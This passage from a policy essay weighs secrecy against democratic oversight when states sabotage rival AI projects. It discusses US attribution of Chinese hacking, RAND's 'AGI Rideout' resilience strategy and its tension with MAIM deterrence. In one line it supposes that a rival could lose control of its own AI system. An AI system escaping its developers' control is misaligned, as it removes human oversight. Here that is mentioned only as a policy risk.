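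No public retaliation seems to have followed either announcement, which suggests that a government can name its attacker without starting a spiral of escalation. But this case is easier than most because the hackers were mainly stealing information, which states expect of each other, and there is no sign that they sabotaged an AI project. American officials had also exposed Chinese operations in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026), so Chinese officials knew from experience that such announcements did not usually lead to anything worse. An accusation of sabotage might anger American voters much more. China may also have retaliated in ways that neither government has mentioned.

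The form of the American response probably helped. Officials seized domains with a court's permission, a small and easily understood act, and made no open-ended threat that they would later have had to carry out. A victim of AI sabotage could similarly publish its evidence and announce a limited response it had already completed. Voters would then learn of the attack and the response at the same time.

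The announcements gave Americans some of the information they needed to judge their own government, but late. Investigators had been following the hackers since 2018, according to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026). Citizens could reasonably ask why the government waited so long to tell them. The affidavit did not name the senators or committees the hackers had attacked, and the Justice Department did not answer questions about it. The Indian Express reports that the attempts on the Senate's networks failed, but intrusions at three Energy Department laboratories in 2024 succeeded.

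They learned even less about what their own government does to China. Lin's accusation about the time centre may be false, but American voters cannot check it. A government that openly attributes attacks has to answer for how it defends the country, but its own attacks stay secret.

Exposure also seems unlikely to stop the attackers for long. American agencies dismantled an Integrity Tech network of more than 200,000 devices in September 2024, but the FBI indicated in an affidavit that other tools linked to the company remained accessible afterwards, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. One of them, FishHub, was still running in March 2026, as Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

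### RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy

Every option so far assumes that states will attack each other's AI projects. A government that saw less need for such attacks would have fewer secrets to manage. Using the invented numbers, if a state could do without 38 of every 100 secret operations, it could carry out the other 62 openly without causing more escalation than before.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that might reduce the need. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each state expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would prioritize avoiding a disaster on the way to AGI and keeping as many options open as possible, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry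 more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Submarines allowed a country to "ride out" a nuclear attack, meaning that enough of its forces would survive to respond afterwards, so leaders had less reason to fire at the first warning. The company whose training run was spoiled could have been similarly resilient. If it had saved copies of the model every few days, tested them carefully and kept them in several places, it might have lost two weeks of work instead of four months. The government would then have had less to retaliate for, and might have found the attack less awkward to admit.

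Most of these defences can also be public. Legislators can debate grants for backup power or rules on protecting model files without revealing much that helps an attacker. Other RAND researchers also favour resilience. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends it alongside mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as part of competing well, which might make it more appealing to politicians who care mainly about staying ahead.

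Resilience helps less if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive lead within weeks, because surviving sabotage would not help a country that had already lost the race. In that case, Hendrycks and Khoja would expect states to threaten sabotage regardless of RAND's advice. Resilience also does not protect a country if a rival loses control of its own system.

Rideout conflicts with MAIM in one important respect. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, since a threat to sabotage a well-protected project deters nobody. If both rivals followed RAND's advice, sabotage would become less useful and threats of it less credible. If only one did, its rival might suspect it of protecting its projects so that it could race ahead safely. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique published on a blog, warns that Beijing could interpret American security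 measures this way.

According to the same critique, the RAND paper rejects preventive attacks on AI infrastructure and proposes two new bodies, one to develop countermeasures quickly and one to monitor foreign AI programmes. Both would need secrecy, because an adversary that learned how the United States planned to defeat its AI-guided weapons could redesign them, and monitoring foreign laboratories means spying on them. The critique also says RAND contradicts itself by doubting that anyone can tell when a rival is close to AGI while expecting the new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. This objection is only partly fair, because a weapon being tested is easier to recognise than an AGI threshold that nobody has defined.

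Rideout would therefore reduce the need for secret attacks without ending secrecy. Much of the remaining secret activity would shift to espionage and defence, which provoke less anger than sabotage and are more familiar to the legislators who oversee them. The gain is largest if leaders believe they can safely come second for a while.

### When full secrecy is still the better choice

Sometimes even a short briefing should wait. If an agent inside a foreign data centre has a day left to escape, a leak could kill him, and a committee can hear about the operation once he is safe. American law already allows such delays.

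A government may also have to keep a secret from the rival itself. Suppose a company's engineers find foreign software in their network and leave it running to learn what the intruder wants. The monitoring is useful only while the intruder believes nobody has noticed. The public has to wait to be told, perhaps for a few weeks, though two or three legislators could know without much danger.

The case for telling almost nobody is strongest for secret concessions made during a crisis. Kennedy's promise to remove US missiles from Turkey might have collapsed if senators or allies had heard of it at the time. That risk justified secrecy while war was possible, but it did not justify misleading congressional committees the following year.

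Permanent secrecy about a policy is much harder to defend. A small democracy next to a powerful and hostile state might have a good argument for it, if merely admitting that it could sabotage its neighbour's AI projects would provoke an attack. That argument hardly applies to the United States, because China already assumes, and says publicly, that American agencies have such abilities.

Officials may argue that some operations are too dangerous for anyone outside the executive to know about. If exposure in the model led to serious escalation half the time instead of 6% of the time, a secret operation would carry an escalation risk of almost 16%, and a briefing that raised the chance of exposure by two percentage points would add another point to that risk. Legislators would have to stop about 6% of such operations to offset the increase, instead of 4%. But a president about to take a one-in-six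 chance of serious escalation also has more need than usual of someone who can object.
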